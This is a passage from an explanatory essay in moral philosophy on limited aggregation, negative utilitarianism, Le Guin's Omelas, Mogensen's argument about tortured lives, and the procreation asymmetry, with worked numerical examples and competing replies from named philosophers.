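Kowalczyk shows that limited aggregationists must choose between two versions of their view. On the ex-ante version, claims depend on each person's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, so the captain should head for the closer island. On the ex-post version, claims depend on what would happen in each possible situation, so he should head for the further one.

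The choice matters for ordinary public works. A broadcaster that puts up a new mast can predict that a worker may fall, while each viewer gains only a clearer picture. On the ex-ante version, each worker has a claim only against a small risk, which the viewers' small benefits might match. On the ex-post version, the claim to consider is that of a worker who may well die, and if it makes the viewers' claims irrelevant, it is hard to see how building any mast could be justified.

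Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies the distinction to longtermists, who argue that we have compelling reasons to improve the lives of the vast number of people who may exist in the far future. In her example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe for 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives on average. But it improves each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, which gives each of them a very weak claim compared with that of someone facing near-certain death.

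Curran argues that these claims are extremely weak on the ex-post version too, because they have to be discounted for how little the intervention changes the probability of the harm. If she is right, people who think we must stop a train to save an unconscious man on the track, however many passengers this delays, should also doubt that we may choose most long-term projects over rescuing people now. Longtermists can use the same argument in reverse, since someone who funds the treatment is choosing ten lives over an average of fifty. But that average comes from a one-in-two-million chance of saving all 100 million people, and the research will almost certainly save nobody.

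### A fixed line

Liao and Lim think these reversals arise because limited aggregationists compare claims with each other, and they propose a fixed threshold instead. Claims above the threshold can be added up and weighed against one another, and claims below it never count against them. When only claims below the threshold compete, Liao and Lim think we may satisfy either side.

They suggest placing the threshold at what human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as being able to think, move and form relationships. Death, paralysis, lost limbs and even lost fingers are above it, and liver spots, hangovers and broken fingernails are below. With this threshold, adding a hangover to each side changes nothing, and removing an option never makes other claims relevant.

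This view is simpler, but it gives up much of what made limited aggregation attractive. Liao and Lim put a very bad case of flu above the threshold, so enough such cases can outweigh a life. Kowalczyk's captain may save the million fingers and let the one islander die, which is what many limited aggregationists wanted to avoid. Below the threshold, we may treat one person's scraped knee instead of a million people's hangovers. It is also unclear how the view applies to terrible but brief pain. A person can still think, move and love after an hour of agony, so Liao and Lim would need to say that losing these abilities for an hour is enough to meet the threshold.

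### Two tyrannies

Economists have studied the same conflict as a problem about ranking societies. Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden (2010) called the two dangers the tyranny of aggregation and the tyranny of non-aggregation. Under the first, tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a great loss to someone badly off. Under the second, a tiny gain to one badly off person can justify great losses to everybody else. They proved that no transitive ranking can avoid both and also meet three other conditions:

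- Weak Pareto: an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it.
- Pigou-Dalton transfer: moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse.
- Replication invariance: a ranking stays the same if we copy every person the same number of times.

Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, examined two versions of the demand for aggregation. Under one, if at least a fixed number *m* of people each gain enough, their gains outweigh a small loss to one person. Sakamoto proved that this version conflicts with protecting the badly off, even without the conditions on transfers and copying.

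A loop of trades shows why. Suppose it is worth taking 1 unit from each of any number of well-off people to raise one badly off person by 10 units, and also worth taking 2 units from anyone to give 5 units each to 100 others. At the start, 6 people are at 20 units and 3,600 people are at 100.

1. Raise each of the 6 poor people by 10, at a cost of 1 to every rich person each time. The poor are now at 30 and the rich at 94.
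2. Take 2 units from a poor person six times, each time giving 5 units to a different 100 rich people. Do this for all six, using new rich people each time. The poor are now at 18 and the rich at 99.

Under the two rules, each change is an improvement or at least no worse, yet everyone ends up worse off than at the start. A transitive ranking therefore cannot satisfy both rules.

In Sakamoto's other version, gains outweigh a small loss to one person only if they go instead to a certain share of the population, say half. The loop then fails, because each time a poor person lost 2 units, about 1,800 people would gain 5. Over the 36 rounds of step 2, each rich person would gain about 90 units and so would not end up worse off. Sakamoto proved that this version is compatible with protecting the badly off and with the standard conditions, except replication invariance. He also proposed a family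 of rankings that satisfy both principles.

If we give up replication invariance, the ranking of two policies for a village could change in a country made up of identical villages. Keeping replication invariance has a worse consequence if we also protect everyone, not only people below a poverty line, from large losses for the sake of small gains to others. Sakamoto proved that we would then have to give absolute priority to the worst-off person, and to the next worst-off in the case of a tie, which is again the tyranny of non-aggregation.

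In cases like Jones's, the share rule also has the odd result that whether the viewers' losses can be added up depends partly on how many people are not watching the match. Voorhoeve's view avoids that result, but only because its verdicts can be cyclic.

### Harming and failing to help

Most of the choices discussed so far are about whom to help. Steuwer defends his view only for cases of saving people from harm, and Kowalczyk notes that the principle of never worsening everyone's prospects could be similarly limited to satisfy deontologists. In the base case, however, the agent causes the suffering.

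Norcross began with a case of this kind, in which the only way to cure a vast number of headaches is to kill an innocent person. He was arguing against other consequentialists and accepted that a deontologist could judge the killing to have the better outcome and still forbid it. So someone can accept every step of the spectrum argument without agreeing that anyone may inflict the agony.

Korbinian Rüger's version of limited aggregation, in *Aggregation with Constraints* (2020), suggests how the two questions fit together. On this view, a very strong individual claim, such as a dying person's claim to be rescued, can work rather like a constraint. It does not change which outcome is best, but it can make choosing that outcome wrong. If a claim to be helped can do this, a claim not to be harmed should be able to do it more easily.

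Suppose instead that Jones is lying unhurt beside the equipment, and the station can broadcast the match only by switching on a transmitter that will shock him for an hour. Someone who thought the station could delay his rescue until the match ended might still object to switching on the transmitter. If the broadcast required the current to pass through his body, the station would be using his agony as a means, and nearly all the deontologists discussed earlier would forbid it.

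The difference between harming someone and failing to save them also matters when the claims on both sides are comparable. Many people would save a thousand strangers' arms rather than one stranger's life, but would not kill someone to save a thousand arms. A limited aggregationist can therefore apply two tests to an act that harms somebody. Each person's benefit must be large enough to count against the harm, and the total benefit must exceed the harm by whatever margin the constraint against harming requires.

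Suppose claims count only if they are at least a fifth as strong as the sufferer's, and a person may inflict harm only to prevent at least fifty times as much. If 20 people will each suffer 30 units unless one person suffers 100, their total is 600. That is enough to justify helping them instead of the one, but not enough to justify making the one suffer, which would require 5,000. With 1,000 people the total is 30,000, and making the one suffer passes both tests, though not Brennan's condition, because none of the thousand has as much at stake as the victim. If each person stands to gain only one unit, their claims are too weak to count, so the act would not be justified even for a trillion people.

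## Is there suffering so bad that no happiness can make up for it?

Limited aggregation does not settle whether one person's agony can be justified when everyone else gains something enormous from it. Ursula K. Le Guin imagined such a case in her short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973).

### Omelas

Omelas is a city of contented, intelligent people who have no kings, soldiers or slaves. A naked, half-starved child with festering sores sits in a cellar under one of its buildings. The child used to scream for help at night and now only whines. If anyone rescued the child, the city's happiness would end at once. All citizens learn about this when they are old enough. Most come to accept it, but sometimes one walks out of the city alone and does not come back.

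Le Guin credited the idea to the American philosopher William James. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), James imagined a world where millions live in permanent happiness on condition that "a certain lost soul on the far-off edge of things" suffers lonely torture. He thought that even if we were tempted to accept, we would find it hideous to enjoy happiness on those terms, and that this revulsion could not come from our experience of consequences. Fyodor Dostoevsky had used a similar case in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), where Ivan asks his brother whether he would make all of humanity happy if he had to torture one little girl to do it. Le Guin had read the novel but forgotten the passage.

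Many readers feel they would refuse such a bargain, and there are two ways to explain why. Jamie Mayerfeld took James's case to support the view that some suffering is too deep for any amount of happiness to outweigh. On this view, Omelas is a worse place than an empty plain. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, suggests instead that we think it is wrong to use the child, whatever the balance of happiness and suffering. He points out that the people who walk away don't improve anything, since the child goes on suffering. Their choice makes more sense if they want no part in a wrong.

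To separate the two explanations, Mogensen moves the child to a distant country. The happiness of Omelas no longer depends on her misery, but the work of rescuing her would destroy it. In this version, he no longer feels that the citizens must give up their happiness to save her. Mayerfeld reported that his reaction to James's case did not change when he removed the assumption that other people were using the victim.

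Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, objects that the new case invites status quo bias, because it begins with a happy city that somebody would have to destroy. He would rather ask whether it would be better to create both the city and the child or neither. He adds that the child's misery, although horrific, is mild compared with the worst suffering, so someone could think that happiness outweighs the child's misery but not the worst suffering.

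Status quo bias could explain why Mogensen would leave the distant child where she is, but not why his reaction changed, since rescuing the child destroys the city's happiness in Le Guin's story too. Vinding's point about the depth of the suffering is harder to answer. Omelas mainly tests our feelings about using people, so both defenders and opponents of unlimited trade-offs need better evidence.

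### Negative utilitarianism

Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) contains the best-known modern statement of the view that suffering has priority over happiness. Popper denied that pain and pleasure lie on one continuous scale, and that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. He thought we have a moral reason to help people who are suffering, but no similar reason to increase the happiness of people who are already doing well. He proposed that we demand the least avoidable suffering for everyone, rather than the greatest happiness.

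In 1958 R. N. Smart named this principle "negative utilitarianism" and attacked it, though Popper was not a utilitarian. Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) describes the principle as one of three rules of thumb that Popper proposed for public policy. Vinding replies, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, that Popper called the fight against suffering a duty and thought that all moral urgency came from suffering.

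Several different views go by the name of negative utilitarianism. Ord distinguishes four:

| View | Does happiness count? | Can enough happiness outweigh a pinprick? | Can enough happiness outweigh agony? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No | No | No |
| Lexical | Only after suffering | No | No |
| Lexical threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak | Yes, but less than suffering | Yes | Yes |

A lexical threshold is a level of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh. "Lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

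Ord objects that the absolute and lexical views would require people to give up far too much. He imagines a paradise in which someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, a pain that the scent of the rose already makes up for. If the only way to prevent the prick were to reduce everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes, a lexical negative utilitarian would have to do it. Vinding again attributes the force of the example to its starting point, a world that already exists. If no world existed yet, he thinks it would not clearly be wrong to create perfectly untroubled people rather than blissful ones who sometimes prick their thumbs. This makes the lexical view easier to accept, but only for someone who already doubts that bliss is better than being untroubled.

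Ord argues that the weak view makes people worse off by their own standards. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, each person's total is 10 − 5 × 10 = −40, so on this view we should stop them all. Vinding answers that we can measure happiness and suffering by how intense they feel, and hold that intense suffering is worse for a person than equally intense happiness is good. A trade that improves someone's life is then never morally bad in itself.

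This answer works, but it brings the weak view very close to ordinary utilitarianism. The two sides now disagree only about how much well-being a given experience takes away. In the base case, one unit of happiness cancels one unit of suffering by stipulation, so a weak negative utilitarian of this kind can accept the total of +900. She doubts that real pleasures and pains often have those sizes.

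According to the lexical-threshold view, the total stops mattering once the suffering is severe enough, so the view cannot be reduced to a choice of units in the same way. Most people who hold it have relied on the horror of particular cases, but Mogensen found that it also follows from principles that many of its opponents accept.

### One tortured life

Mogensen's argument is about whole lives. A life is worth living if it is above a zero level, and not worth living if it is below. He calls the lives just below zero "lousy" and the most terrible ones "tortured". He then compares populations, using three principles about how such comparisons work:

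- **Completeness:** of any two populations, either one is better than the other or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** the principle that the spectrum argument relies on, here applied to "at least as good as".
- **Separability:** adding the same people to two populations never changes how they compare.

Separability means we can ignore people whom our choice doesn't affect. Without it, as Derek Parfit observed, we might have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children, because the number of happy Egyptians could change the value of adding a person now.

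The argument also depends on two claims about value. The torture premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives. The outweighing premise is that, for any number of good lives, adding them to the world along with enough lousy lives is worse than adding nobody.

Denying the torture premise can mean accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion is that a large enough number of people with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. In the reverse version, a large enough number of people with lousy lives would be worse than ten billion people in lifelong agony. Many philosophers find both conclusions hard to believe.

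Half of the proof shows that if many tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones, so is a single tortured life. If it were not, by completeness one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say 1,000.

1. Add a tortured life to both sides. Two tortured lives are at least as good as 1,000 lousy lives and one tortured life.
2. Go back to the original comparison and add 1,000 lousy lives to both sides. One tortured life and 1,000 lousy lives are at least as good as 2,000 lousy lives.
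3. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as 2,000 lousy lives.

Repeating these steps shows that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones, which contradicts the torture premise if its number is ten billion. The same contradiction follows with any number in place of 1,000, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives.

The other half of the argument brings in happiness. Suppose we add any number of blissful lives to the world as it is. By the outweighing premise, also adding some number of lousy lives, say a trillion, would make the enlarged world worse than the original. One tortured life is worse than a trillion lousy ones, so by separability, replacing the lousy lives with one tortured life makes the enlarged world worse still. By transitivity, the original world is better than the world with the added blissful lives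 and one tortured life, however many blissful lives we add.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. He published the argument in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024 to find out what people must accept if they reject it. The conclusion also does not settle the base case, because an hour of agony in eighty good years does not make a life tortured, and a claim about which populations are better does not establish what anyone is permitted to do.

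### The benevolent world-exploder

If no amount of good can outweigh one tortured life, and such lives will almost certainly occur in the future, it seems it would be better if nobody were ever born again. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this difficulty in 1955 against his own view that some evils cannot be counterbalanced. R. N. Smart made it famous in 1958 by arguing that a negative utilitarian who could destroy the world would have a duty to do so. J. J. C. Smart called such a person a "benevolent world exploder".

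In *Would extinction be so bad?*, Crisp (2021) imagines an asteroid that will end all life on Earth unless you deflect it. He compares the outcomes using a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you imagine living through all the experiences yourself. Crisp would not readily accept an offer from God to live through every pain and pleasure that would occur if life went on. He then asks whether you would rather stop existing at once or go through an hour of electric-shock torture followed by a period of happiness. He thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of happiness could make up for the torture. He claims only that extinction might be good.

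People who have never been tortured may underestimate how bad it is. Crisp quotes Jacobo Timerman, who was tortured in Argentina and could not convey the pain, and the writer Harriet Martineau, who could not recall her own agonies once they had passed. But someone being tortured would give up almost anything to make it stop, so they are not well placed to judge what decades of happiness are worth either. Ord's objection about people's own interests also applies to Crisp's view. If a woman would go through the hour to live another forty years with her children, Crisp's view implies that she is wrong about her own good, and would be wrong however many years she gained.

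In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that ordinary utilitarians have the same problem, because they would have to kill everyone, even in a paradise without suffering, if they could replace us with beings who were slightly happier in total. He finds killing to produce more happiness worse than the negative utilitarian's killing to prevent horrors, which he likens to a vet putting down an injured animal.

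Knutsson adds that followers of both theories have practical reasons not to try to kill everyone. If only humans died out, more wild animals might live and suffer, and if everything died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Anyone known to be willing to kill everyone will also find it hard to get others to cooperate. Knutsson's comparison is a good reply to a utilitarian who uses the objection to defend her own theory, but not to a deontologist, who can reject both theories because neither contains a constraint against killing.

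Vinding points out that someone can accept a lexical threshold without being a utilitarian. She may think that murder and death are also great evils, or that constraints forbid killing people to improve the world. She may also believe that humanity will eventually abolish extreme suffering. Vinding doubts that extinction would be bad if it happened without violence, because people stopped having children.

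Constraints against killing explain why the world-exploder acts wrongly, but not why anyone should deflect Crisp's asteroid, since someone who leaves it alone kills nobody. A deontologist can still say that the eight billion people alive now have a claim to be saved, which seems a good reason to deflect it. But they would also have this claim if none of them could have children, so it does not explain why many people would regret the loss of all later generations too.

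Mogensen suggests that defenders of the lexical-threshold view could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live below it. The view would then be less alarming, but it would also lose most of its point, since the people whose suffering persuaded its defenders would probably be above the threshold.

### Ways out

People who find the implications for extinction unacceptable have to reject one of the principles in Mogensen's proof. Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and he thinks the drawbacks of giving up separability are too great, for the reason Parfit gave.

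Completeness is easier to doubt. Two very different populations may not be equally good even if neither is better, and the same may be true of two very different albums or careers. But the proof uses completeness only to get from many tortured lives down to one. Without it, there is still some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, that no number of good lives can make up for. Mogensen cites an estimate that about 10²⁸ people can be expected to live in the future. If one in a billion billion of them had a tortured life, there would be ten billion such lives.

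Ordinary utilitarians reject the torture premise and accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. The spectrum argument also supports this position. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* describes a difficulty for utilitarians who defend Parfit's original conclusion by saying that even comfortable people in rich countries have lives barely worth living. On their view, a life that falls just short of being worth living may be only slightly worse than a comfortable life in a rich country. They must then say that enough lives like that would be worse than billions of people being tortured from birth to death.

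Someone could try to avoid both claims by saying that the tortured lives and the huge number of lousy lives cannot be compared. Mogensen shows that this still leads to an uncomfortable result. Adding the good lives and enough lousy ones is worse than adding nobody. So if adding the good lives and the tortured ones were at least as good as adding nobody, it would be better than adding the good lives and the lousy ones. The tortured lives would then be better than the lousy ones, and the two could be compared after all. Adding the good lives and the tortured ones is therefore not at least as good as adding nobody. This means it would not be worse if everyone died out now, provided enough tortured lives lay ahead, however many blissful lives came with them.

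The remaining option is to reject the outweighing premise and hold that some lives are so good that adding them can justify adding any number of lousy lives. One way is to give each life two scores, one for deep goods and evils, such as a meaningful life or its ruin, and one for minor pleasures and discomforts. We total each score separately and compare the deep totals first. Suppose an excellent life scores (1, 50), a lousy life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−5, −100). One excellent life and a million lousy lives add up to (1, −999,950), which is better than adding no lives, (0, 0). Ten excellent lives and one tortured life add up to (5, 400), which is also better than adding no lives, so happiness can still outweigh torture.

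The choice affects how we judge the world as it is. Most creatures that can fare well or badly are non-human animals, and huge numbers of them die young. A cod may produce a million young, almost none of which live to reproduce. Mogensen thinks such brief lives may well be slightly worse than no life at all. If the outweighing premise is true, their numbers could easily make the world bad on balance. An optimist can reject the premise and hold that no number of slightly bad animal lives can outweigh the best human ones, but must then accept that a few excellent lives could justify breeding trillions of slightly miserable animals.

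### Just below the threshold

Ord uses the spectrum argument against lexical thresholds. He argues that if enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick but not agony, there must be two nearly identical levels of suffering, one infinitely worse than the other.

Knutsson answers that a defender of the threshold doesn't have to call some suffering "infinitely worse", and can say just that it is worse than any number of certain lesser things. Vinding adds that Ord assumes all value can be represented by ordinary numbers, which guarantees that enough small amounts exceed any large one. This is a fair criticism of Ord's version of the argument, but the original spectrum argument doesn't make that assumption, so it still applies.

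*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a blog post, argues that if the threshold depends on how intense one person's suffering is, it would be better for a billion people to suffer just short of it than for one person to pass it. A mugger could threaten to torture one person unless you inflicted the slightly lesser torment on a million others, then demand ten more victims, then another ten, and you would never have reason to refuse. If the threshold depends instead on everyone's total suffering, the post argues, a very small addition, such as someone stepping on a toy brick, could cross it and so matter more than the greatest joy of millions of people. Whether it did might depend on whether someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago, because past suffering would count toward the total.

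A reader who defends the lexical view replied that suffering just short of the extreme feels very different from extreme suffering, and that a series of reductions need not lead from one to the other. Someone who starts at 1 and subtracts a third, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, will never get down to 0.2. But other series do get that low, and the spectrum argument's sequence goes from agony to a dust speck in 44 steps. The defender must deny that any such sequence runs from extreme suffering to mild pain, which is hard to believe of burns or toothache.

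Nebel's solution is to let the threshold be vague and some outcomes be incomparable. He also scores outcomes on an important dimension and a trivial one, but he does not let every important loss outweigh every trivial gain. Suppose that an important loss of more than 10 units outweighs any trivial gain, and that a loss of exactly 10 outweighs gains of up to 1,000. A loss of 5 then outweighs trivial gains of less than 500, but if the gains are larger, neither outcome is better.

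Suppose we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or cure the minor headaches of a great many people. Nebel thinks that if there are enough headaches, we may do either. But if the torture would last a year, it would be wrong to cure the headaches instead, however many there were. On this view, as the torture gets longer, it first becomes impossible to say which is worse, and only later is the torture worse than any number of headaches. The point at which each change happens is vague.

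Some neighbouring levels of suffering must still differ in how they compare with the headaches. Nebel thinks this is no stranger than one life being excellent while another almost exactly like it is not. A critic may reply that much more depends on where suffering becomes impossible to outweigh than on where we stop calling a life excellent. Nebel answers that common morality already gives great weight to vague distinctions, such as whether a patient's consent was informed.

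In the base case, Nebel's view implies that if 100 units of suffering amount to an important loss above the threshold, no number of one-unit pleasures can make up for it. If they amount to a smaller loss, enough pleasures make the two outcomes incomparable. But important goods can still outweigh important evils, so Nebel can allow that the happiness of Omelas, which is much more than a collection of trivial pleasures, outweighs the child's misery.

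### A small chance of agony

Lexical views also have trouble with risk, as the philosopher Michael Huemer argued. Mogensen sets this objection aside because the torture premise is itself lexical, so anyone who finds the objection decisive already has a reason to reject his proof.

In Nebel's version of Huemer's case, you can give to a charity that is certain to hand out millions of lollipops, or to one that has some probability of freeing enslaved children. If freeing the children is lexically better, meaning better than any number of lollipops, how probable must it be for you to have to choose the second charity? If any probability is enough, you could hardly do anything except pursue such chances, and absolute constraints have a similar problem. But the lexical priority never affects a real decision if it applies only when success is certain.

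An intermediate probability cutoff leads to a paradox. Suppose you must choose the lollipops over trying to free children whenever the chance of freeing them is below 1 percent, and two charities each have an independent 0.9 percent chance of doing so. You should not give to either charity alone, but you should give to both, because together they have a nearly 1.8 percent chance.

Nebel avoids this by multiplying the important gains by their probabilities and applying his threshold to the result. Suppose two charities each have a 50 percent chance of producing 15 units of important good, and the threshold is 10. Giving to one produces 7.5 units on average, so you may give to it or buy lollipops instead. Giving to both produces 15 on average, so you must give to both if you can.

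It may seem odd that you must support both charities when you would not have to support either alone. Nebel compares this to promising two children a cookie each. If you have already eaten one cookie, he thinks, you may do no further wrong by eating the other. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the children the second charity would free have as much at stake whether or not you have already failed the others.

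Nebel's view also implies that choosing the important charity is always permissible, however small its chance of success. He does not entirely welcome this result, but he notes that tiny probabilities cause problems for ordinary expected-value reasoning too. He adds that Huemer's case is unrealistic, because a small benefit given to millions of people will probably change a few of their lives in important ways. Similarly, a minor nuisance imposed on millions may drive one of them to despair, so a policy-maker who wants to avoid extreme suffering cannot ignore mild suffering.

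## Is it permissible to create new lives when some of them will be miserable?

Suppose a scientist can found a colony on an empty planet by creating 1,000 people from stored eggs and sperm. The colony will never affect anyone who already exists. She expects 999 of the colonists to have good lives, each with 50 more units of happiness than of suffering, and one to have a wretched life with 1,000 more units of suffering than of happiness. She can't tell in advance which of them it will be. The total is

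999 × 50 − 1,000 = +48,950.

Much of what makes the base case objectionable is missing here. The scientist takes nothing from anyone. She doesn't use the miserable colonist as a means, because the other 999 would live just as well without him. Nor does she make him worse off than he would otherwise have been, since otherwise he would not exist. Johann Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, recalls an old Yiddish joke in which someone who says it would be better never to have been born is told that not one person in ten thousand is so lucky.

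The happy colonists would lose nothing by never being created. So one person will have a terrible life to complain about if the scientist goes ahead, and nobody will have any complaint if she doesn't.

### The procreation asymmetry

Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, answered the objection that utilitarians must want people to have as many happy children as possible. He took utilitarianism to require that everyone who exists be as happy as possible, which doesn't require adding people. He imagined a king who promises the people of Fervia that their general happiness will soon rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. The average will go up, but no existing Fervian will be happier. Narveson thought that a couple who have a child to increase the general happiness make the same mistake. The child isn't happier than he was before he was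 born, and, side effects aside, neither is anybody else.

Narveson reached a different answer about misery. The duty to relieve suffering has the form "for any person, if that person is suffering, help them". A couple don't break this rule by having no children, but they do break it if they knowingly have a child who will suffer all his life from an inherited disease, because there is then a suffering person whose suffering they could have prevented. Narveson compared this to promising, where we must keep the promises we make but don't have to make as many as possible in order to keep them.

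Jeff McMahan later named this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, describes it as the view that if a person would have a miserable life, that is a reason not to create them, but if they would have a life worth living, that is not, on its own, a reason to create them. In the colony, the 999 happy lives therefore don't count, which leaves only the −1,000. Adding a million more happy colonists would not change that total.

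McMahan thinks most of us believe that we have a moral reason not to create a miserable person, but no comparable reason to create a happy one. He finds these beliefs very hard to justify together. Bennett's *On maximizing happiness* (1978) argued that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will then experience real misery. But if we create a happy person, an actual person will experience real happiness. If we create neither, nobody is deprived of happiness and nobody is spared misery.

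### What about ordinary parents?

Every life contains some pain. If that pain counts against creating the life, and the joy counts for nothing, then all parents do something that needs an excuse. McMahan concludes that anyone who accepts the Asymmetry must let joy cancel the pain in the same life without letting it count as a reason to create that life. He calls this "strikingly ad hoc" and admits that he doesn't know why joy should count in one way but not the other.

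Frick defends the distinction with the example of a tennis professional deciding whether to play an amateur in public. Losing would be humiliating, and winning would bring no glory because everybody expects it, so winning gives him no reason to play. He will certainly lose some points, but this is no reason to refuse the match if he will win enough others to cancel them. If he has some other reason to play, such as raising money for charity, he may. In the same way, a couple who want a child may have one if the child's life will be good overall.

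This does not help the scientist, because the joy of the 999 is not part of the wretched colonist's life. It may not fully help parents either, since some children do turn out to have wretched lives. Suppose the chance is one in a thousand and the numbers are the same as in the colony. If a couple counts only the misery, the expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit, and no benefit to the child offsets it. Their own wish for a child might outweigh that unit, but then they are using a benefit to themselves to justify the child's risk of a dreadful life, which is a strange way to explain why it is all right to have children.

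A defender of the Asymmetry can reply that the couple should consider the child's prospects as a whole. The same possible child has 999 chances of a good life and one chance of a dreadful life, so the good prospect can cancel the bad one. This reply is strongest when luck determines how the child's life goes. It is weaker for an inherited disease, since a child who has it was never going to have a good life. The reply also supports the scientist, whose colonists each have the same prospects. Anyone who wants to allow parenthood and forbid the colony therefore has to explain why a thousand couples may together do what the scientist may not do alone.

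In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer proposes that the suffering in a future life can require us not to create it, while the happiness can permit us to create it but cannot require us to. If the happiness of the 999 can help to permit a life that somebody else will find unbearable, the scientist is free to found the colony or not. That is close to what most people believe about having children. But it is far from clear that their happiness can do this. Seana Shiffrin doubted that a pure benefit could justify imposing a harm without consent even when the same person receives both. Frick answers her that parents mostly expose their children to harm rather than impose it, as they do when they send them to school.

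### Benatar's comparison

The South African philosopher David Benatar accepts that parenthood is wrong. He argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, restates the argument as a comparison between a world in which some person exists and a world in which that person never does:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
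|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing with respect to pain, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it. Existing is not better with respect to pleasure, because missing pleasures are bad only if somebody is deprived of them. So never existing has one advantage and existing has none, however much pleasure or pain a life contains. On this view, the scientist would harm all 1,000 colonists, not just one.

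Benatar supports the table by pointing to what it explains, including the Asymmetry and why we are sad about people suffering in distant places but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

The main difficulty is in the row about pleasure. If pleasure is good and its absence is not, pleasure would seem to be better than its absence. Bradley (2010) shows in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* that this follows from both usual definitions of "good", as "better than its absence" or as "better than something neutral". Benatar might say that the absence of pleasure has no value at all, not even zero, when nobody exists to miss it, because it is not a state of any person. But the absence of pain in someone who never exists is not a state of any person either, so it would have no value either, and never existing would lose its one advantage.

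Other critics explain the judgements Benatar relies on differently. Elizabeth Harman thinks we have stronger reasons not to cause suffering than to cause happiness. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this insufficient because it doesn't explain why adding decades of happiness to an existing person's life seems so much more important than creating somebody who will enjoy decades of happiness.

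Draper accepts all four entries in the table and rejects only the conclusion. She thinks that pain is bad unconditionally, whereas a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. Suppose Jane would have a very happy life. By the values that hold if she exists, her life is better than her never existing. By the values that hold if she never exists, her pleasure is worth nothing and her pain still counts, so it is better that she never exists. Neither set of values has priority, so Draper concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable. A wretched life is worse than no life by both sets of values. Her view therefore supports an objection to creating miserable people but not to creating happy ones, although it gives the scientist little guidance when she must create both kinds of people or neither.

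### Conditional reasons

Frick tries to explain the Asymmetry by arguing that well-being matters only because people matter. Utilitarians, by contrast, treat well-being as something to promote, so for them it makes no deep difference whether we make an existing person happier or add a happy person. On Frick's view, we can be concerned for an existing person who lacks happiness, but if we don't create a happy person, there is nobody to be concerned about. Our reasons to make someone's life go well therefore depend on that person existing, just as our reasons to keep a promise depend on having made it.

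But if all such reasons began only when the child existed, they would come too late to count against creating a miserable one. Frick avoids this by putting the whole conditional inside the reason:

I have a moral reason to [if I create a person, give that person a life at least worth living].

One can comply either by giving the person such a life or by creating nobody. Parents who know that their child's life would be unbearable can comply only by not having the child, so they have a reason not to have one. Parents who could give a child a good life can comply either way, so they have no reason to prefer having one. Similarly, a climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Mount Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it.

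Frick's theory also has to deal with Parfit's non-identity problem. A woman can have a moderately happy child now, or wait and have a different child who will be very happy. Almost everyone thinks she should wait, even though waiting would not be better for the first child, who would then never exist. Theories that count only people who already exist, or only people who will exist whatever she does, explain why nobody has to have happy children, but they give her no reason to wait. Frick adds another conditional requirement about which child to choose.

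In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones. Aaron (2022) argues that Frick's comparisons with promises and similar cases fail, and that his starting point, that we should act for the sake of people, does not lead to his conclusion. The Everest comparison seems to favour Frick unfairly. A climber needs a mask only to avoid suffocating, but happiness is part of what makes a life worth having, so it is more like the view from the summit, which *is* a reason to climb.

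In the colony case, Frick's principle gives the scientist a reason to refuse, because she knows she will create one person whose life is not worth living. The other 999 lives give her no reason to go ahead, so she would need a reason of another kind. Frick argues that the Asymmetry is compatible with a moral concern for the long-term survival of humanity. If the colony were humanity's last chance, that concern might be enough to justify going ahead.

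### Counting the happy lives

Totalists, who rank populations by their total well-being, reject the second half of the Asymmetry. They think that a happy life is worth creating because it makes the world better, and that the scientist should found the colony. McMahan finds the consequences unacceptable. On this view, failing to create a happy person would be as bad as creating an equally miserable one, unless we appeal to some difference between harming and not benefiting.

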